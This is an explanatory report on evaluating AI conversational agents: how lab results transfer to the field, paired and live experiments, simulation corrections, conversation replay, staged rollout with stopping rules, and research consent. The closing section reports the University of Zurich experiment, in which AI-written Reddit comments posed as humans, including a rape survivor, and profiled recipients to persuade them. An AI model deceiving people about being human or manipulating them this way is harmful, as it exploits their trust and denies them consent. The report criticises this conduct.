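Without industrial–organisational psychology, the overall correlation between laboratory and field effects falls to 0.55. Even a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with poor forecasts of effect size. Mitchell expressed every effect as a correlation, and the average was 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field. The difference between a laboratory effect and its field counterpart had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a typical forecasting error was about as large as a typical effect.

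The row for small effects is probably the most relevant to AI facilitators. ArgumentBot changed people's ratings of a discussion by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06 to 0.10, which is small by the usual convention. If findings about agents transfer like other findings in psychology, more than one in five effects of that size would reverse in the field. Chance probably accounts for some of these reversals, because the measured value of an effect close to zero can easily be positive in one study and negative in another.

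A single agent test may predict real use less well than these figures suggest. Each figure is an average over many studies, which removes much of the random error present in a single trial. Researchers are also more likely to review topics that have produced results. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

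Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, looked for more closely matched studies. They started with about 80 papers from economics, sociology and political science, and kept 12 in which researchers had explicitly paired a laboratory experiment with a field one. The rank correlation between the laboratory and field effects was again 0.73.

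Coppock and Green advise caution about that number. One pair of studies compared how many computer mazes people solved in the laboratory with how fast they ran a playground race in the field. Another compared Canadian students with temporary workers in Burkina Faso. Researchers also choose which comparisons to publish, and this can change the correlation. In an invented example with eight pairs, leaving out two raises it from 0.14 to 0.76.

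### Running the same agents in both settings

A company can get better evidence from a paired design, which tests the same agents in role-played sessions and in live use, with the same kinds of task and the same measure of success. The company then checks whether each agent's effect has the same size and direction in both settings, and whether the agents rank in the same order.

The comparison is reliable only if the role-played and live halves of the study match closely. Each agent should have the same underlying model, instructions and tools in both halves, and the same scorer should judge both sets of conversations. If 40% of live requests are for refunds, refunds should also make up 40% of the role-played tasks, or get that weight in the average. In the live half, the study should assign each user to an agent at random.

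The Pittsburgh bus competition, in which two agents swapped places between the control test and live use, shows how much care field testing takes. Black and colleagues ran the live test within a single timetable period so that changes to the buses wouldn't affect the results. They rotated the agents every two days to give each one the same number of weekdays and weekends, and someone who rang twice in a day got the same agent both times. Even so, one agent could take several calls at once, while callers to the other two sometimes got a busy signal.

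Coppock and Green found no researchers who had changed one feature of an experiment and held the rest fixed. A company could do this by comparing three groups. In the first, strangers play customers with invented tasks. In the second, actual customers role-play the same tasks, and in the third, customers bring their own requests. Any difference in results between the first two groups comes from who the people are, and any difference between the last two comes mainly from having a real request.

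Comparing rankings requires more agents than most tests include. With three agents, the rankings from role-play and real use would match perfectly one time in six by chance. The table gives the lowest rank correlation that chance would reach at most 5% of the time.

| Number of agents | Rank correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Not possible |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
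| 20 | 0.38 |

Even a correlation that is unlikely to be due to chance may be weak. If ten agents give a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 30 agents, it would run from about 0.45 to 0.85. The correlation also depends on the mix of agents. Adding two very poor agents raises it because they will come last on almost any test, but this doesn't help a buyer choose between the best three.

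### Twenty-seven experiments on a live assistant

Large companies can collect many such pairs because they constantly test new versions of their products. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 experiments on Meta's deployed conversational assistant. The experiments gave 489 comparisons between a new version and the one it might replace.

Before each experiment, the researchers had the new version reply to a fixed set of test cases, 4,832 in the main set. For each reply, a program trained on records of real users estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours. The researchers averaged these estimates, subtracted the old version's average, and used a formula fitted to earlier experiments to predict the change in engagement. The live experiment then measured engagement over seven days.

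The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers froze the formula. The raw score is the program's estimate without the formula.

| | Formula | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Definite predictions | 75 | 72 |
| Correct | 58 | 24 |
| Wrong direction | 0 | 31 |
| Live result inconclusive | 17 | 17 |

The formula also identified 58 of the 68 changes that were significant in live use. Most of its advantage over the raw score came from accounting for whether the new version belonged to a more or less capable tier of models than the old one. When the tiers differed, 31 of the raw score's 32 definite predictions were in the wrong direction. When the tiers were the same, the formula got 25 of 42 right and the raw score got 23 of 40. A developer choosing between two sets of instructions for one model would therefore gain little from the formula.

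The raw score had no obvious fault, so the researchers could hardly have found such a consistent reversal without live results. Although Li and colleagues made each prediction before the relevant experiment, they planned the analysis after they knew the outcomes, which weakens the evidence. The 113 comparisons also provide less evidence than 113 independent ones would, because comparisons within an experiment often share the same old version.

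Engagement is also a doubtful measure of success. A user may come back within six hours because the first answer was wrong. In Kirk's month-long trial, people grew more attached to a friendly AI without any discernible benefit to their emotional or social health. A company could use the same paired method to predict whether users solve their problems, if it measured that outcome in the live experiments.

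### Predicting the next community

If the agent works in one housing co-operative, it may still fail in the next. Suppose the company tries it in eight, with invented results. In each co-operative, a random half of the discussions get the agent. Randomising within each one is important, because co-operatives that volunteer for the agent may get on better than those that refuse. (Members who have seen the agent in one discussion may behave differently in the next one without it, so it is safer to randomise separate committees where there are enough of them.)

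The agent raises the share of members willing to meet again by 5 points on average, with a standard error of 2.5. The true effect varies between co-operatives with a standard deviation of 6. The 95% interval for the average is:

$$5 \pm 1.96 \times 2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.1 \text{ to } 9.9$$

This looks encouraging, but it describes the average co-operative. The interval for one new co-operative also has to include the variation between them:

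$$5 \pm 2.45 \times \sqrt{6^2 + 2.5^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{about } {-11} \text{ to } 21$$

The multiplier is larger because eight co-operatives give only a rough estimate of the variation. (An equally cautious interval for the average would be −0.9 to 10.9, which includes zero.) If the effects follow a normal curve with these values, the agent does harm in about one co-operative in five.

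The company can't fix this by studying the same co-operatives for longer. The second row of the table shows what would happen if the company could measure the effect in each of the eight exactly. The third row assumes 30 co-operatives, with as many discussions in each as in the original study.

| Invented data | Interval for the average | Interval for a new co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| Eight co-operatives | 0.1 to 9.9 | −11 to 21 |
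| The same eight, measured exactly | 0.8 to 9.2 | −11 to 21 |
| Thirty co-operatives | 2.5 to 7.5 | −8 to 18 |

To narrow the ranges in the last column much further, the company has to explain why the effects differ. If most of the variation comes from how heated the discussions are, it can measure that in the new co-operative and reweight its results to match.

The company should then test whether this explanation can predict results. It leaves out one co-operative, fits its formula to the other seven, and compares the predicted effect in the missing one with the actual effect. It repeats this for each of the eight. The company must choose the formula afresh each time using only the seven, or information from the missing co-operative will influence the prediction.

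Eight such checks can expose a bad method, but a bad method can still pass them all. If the 95% intervals really contain the true effect only 80% of the time, all eight checks would still succeed about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), assuming they are independent. The comparison also has to allow for random error in the effect measured in the missing co-operative. Leaving out the co-operative least like the rest is probably the most informative check, since the next customer may be unusual too.

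### Adding a few human conversations to many simulated ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that uses a few human conversations to correct the results of many simulated ones. The developer runs simulated users on a large number of scenarios and has people complete a random sample of the same scenarios. The human results show how far off the simulator is, and the developer corrects the simulated average by that amount:

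$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the agent succeeds with the simulated user and 0 if it fails, and $Y$ is defined the same way for the human. $N$ is the number of simulated conversations, and $n$ is the number of scenarios that people also completed.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated conversations. In the 200 scenarios that people also tried, it succeeds 74% of the time with the simulator and 62% with people. The simulated rate is therefore 12 points too high, and subtracting 12 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 58%. This is lower than 62% because those 200 scenarios were probably slightly easier than the rest, judging by the agent's higher simulated success rate on them.

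If the scenarios people tried were chosen at random, the corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is. But a bad simulator can make the estimate less precise than the human results alone, which have a standard error of 3.4 points here. A weighted version of the method avoids this by applying only part of the correction when the simulator predicts the human results poorly.

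| Scenarios where human and simulated results disagree (invented data) | Standard error, simple version | Standard error, weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 40% | 4.4 points | 3.4 points |

Even the better simulator saves fairly few human conversations, because much of the variation in pass-or-fail results is due to chance. Suppose an agent's success rate with people is spread evenly between 40% and 80% across scenarios. A simulator that predicted each rate exactly would make 100 human conversations about as informative as 106 without it. If the agent instead succeeded 95% of the time in half the scenarios and 25% in the other half, the same simulator would make 100 conversations about as informative as 200.

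The method therefore helps most when scenarios differ greatly in difficulty and the simulator's results show which are hard. It would have done little to predict whether Bean's participants could name a medical condition, because the results from simulated patients gave almost no indication of which cases people would find hard.

The correction also applies only to the kind of people whose data it is based on. To estimate success with real users, the developer needs outcomes from a random sample of real conversations, and a simulated version of each one.

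### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a live service can also replay old conversations to a new agent, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Because the logged user can't react to the new reply, the rest of the old conversation may not fit it. Suppose the old agent offered a customer two flights, and the customer wrote "the second one, please". If the new agent asks for a travel date instead, the customer's reply no longer makes sense. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which studies the effect of editing an assistant's earlier replies, acknowledges the same problem.

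*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to measure how much this matters. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet gradually grows into software for a whole company. At the end, the user asks for a timeline to build it within a couple of months, and the model passes only if it says this is unrealistic.

Replaying recorded user messages barely changed the overall pass rate, but the result of a test case often depended on which model's conversation the messages came from. On the same 200 test cases, models passed 36.5% of the time when the simulated user reacted to them and 35.0% when they received recorded messages. The researchers then took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and swapped the user's messages. Messages from the successful conversation turned 45.8% of the failures into passes, and messages from the failed conversation turned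 54.2% of the passes into failures. When models received messages from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of the results changed.

The model in the original conversations evidently influenced the recorded user messages. A developer who replays an old agent's conversations in full may therefore pass on some of its successes and mistakes to the new agent. The 3.6% may understate ordinary variation, because a fresh conversation with the same model would also have produced different user messages. But that variation would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

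Williams and colleagues avoided most of this problem by stopping after one reply. A simulated user could instead continue the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Li and colleagues found that three simulated turns raised an accuracy score from 68% to 82%, while eight turns raised it only to 76%. On a broader set of comparisons, the gain from three turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit is uncertain.

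Agents that use tools create a further difficulty, because circumstances may change before a developer replays a request. For example, a flight that the user asked to change may have already left. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. They had one language model imitate the tools' responses and another try to tell the imitation from the original. The second model mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

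Some failures are too rare for any of these methods to detect reliably. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million.

### Releasing an agent in stages

The remaining uncertainty is a reason to introduce an agent gradually. In the first stage, silent running, the agent reads live conversations and drafts replies that no user sees. In the co-operatives, an experienced mediator could mark each draft as useful, pointless or harmful. The users and their disputes are real and current, but this stage, like replay, can't show how users would react to the agent's messages.

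In the second stage, the agent sends messages to users while a supervisor oversees it. The chairperson might approve each message before it appears, or watch and step in, as the physicians did in AMIE's clinic study. The company should record every message the supervisor changes or blocks, because users would otherwise have received it.

Next, the company gives the unsupervised agent to a small random share of users and compares them with everyone else. It should assign the agent by user rather than by conversation, so that returning users keep the same service. If the results are good, it increases the share in steps. It can keep a small group on the old service afterwards, because the effect may change over months.

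The company should write down its stopping rules before the first stage begins. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad week. For example, a shop whose current service makes a serious error in one conversation in 1,000 might decide to pause the new agent if it makes six or more in its first 2,000 conversations.

| Agent's true error rate (invented data) | Expected errors in 2,000 | Chance of a pause |
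|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 4 | 21% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 10 | 93% |

This rule would rarely stop an acceptable agent and would usually catch a very bad one, but it would miss most agents that double the error rate. A lower limit would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. The shop has to decide whether missing a bad agent or stopping an acceptable one is worse, and it can decide more honestly before it has seen any errors.

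Rules about benefits need similar care. If a company checks its data five times at regular intervals, testing for a significant difference at the usual 5% level each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%.

Each stage also needs enough conversations. A shop that has 20,000 conversations a week and gives the agent 5% of them will reach 2,000 in two weeks. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63% in the share of problems solved, the shop needs about 4,300 conversations in each group, which the agent will reach in a little over four weeks. A federation of co-operatives with 50 discussions a week would need most of a year to reach 2,000, even if it used the agent in all of them. For rare harms, the federation would have to rely on supervision for much longer.

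The safest policy is to return the agent to silent running after each substantial update, though a short period of it may be enough after a small change.

### Consent and the University of Zurich experiment

Field tests also raise the question of whether people have agreed to take part. The best-known dispute concerns r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In April 2025, its moderators told members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been secretly testing AI-written comments on them for several months.

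The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary users. The AI's characters included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a language model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers didn't ask the members or moderators for permission, and the forum's rules didn't allow undisclosed AI comments.

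The researchers reported in their draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. They defended the secrecy by saying that people would have behaved differently if they had known. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that society needs to know how persuasive such systems are because others could use them maliciously.

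The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit said it would make formal legal demands.

The argument for secrecy has some force, because people who know that an account is testing how well it can persuade them may resist, and a laboratory can't reproduce a forum where people argue about things they care about. Companies also compare versions of their products without asking each user, but people using a chatbot know that they are talking to a machine. The forum's members thought they were hearing from a person who had lived through something terrible, and they had no chance to refuse to take part.

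Because the agents concealed that they were AI, the experiment is also weak evidence about how persuasive a labelled AI would be in the same forum. An honest agent couldn't claim to have survived a rape, for example. The comparison with human comments also wasn't randomised, because people choose which posts to answer.

Researchers can study persuasion in other ways. Costello and colleagues found large and lasting effects on belief in conspiracy theories among people who had agreed to take part in a study. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Using a copy avoids experimenting on members, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

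A facilitator needs even less secrecy, since its users will know about it in normal use. The company can ask the co-operative's committee for permission, tell members that an AI may join some discussions over the next two months, label its messages and let people opt out. The company can still choose the discussions at random and not tell members which results it expects. Replaying old conversations requires permission too. The people who contributed to WildChat, for example, explicitly agreed to the release of their chats.

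Consent is harder to arrange for groups than for individuals, because one member's refusal affects the whole group. If each person has a 90% chance of consenting, and decides independently, everyone will consent in only 53% of six-person groups. The company could have the agent ignore anyone who refuses, but a facilitator that ignores one side of a quarrel may make it worse. If the company studies only groups in which everyone consents, they will probably be calmer than the rest, and the field trial will be as short of heated discussions as the laboratory.
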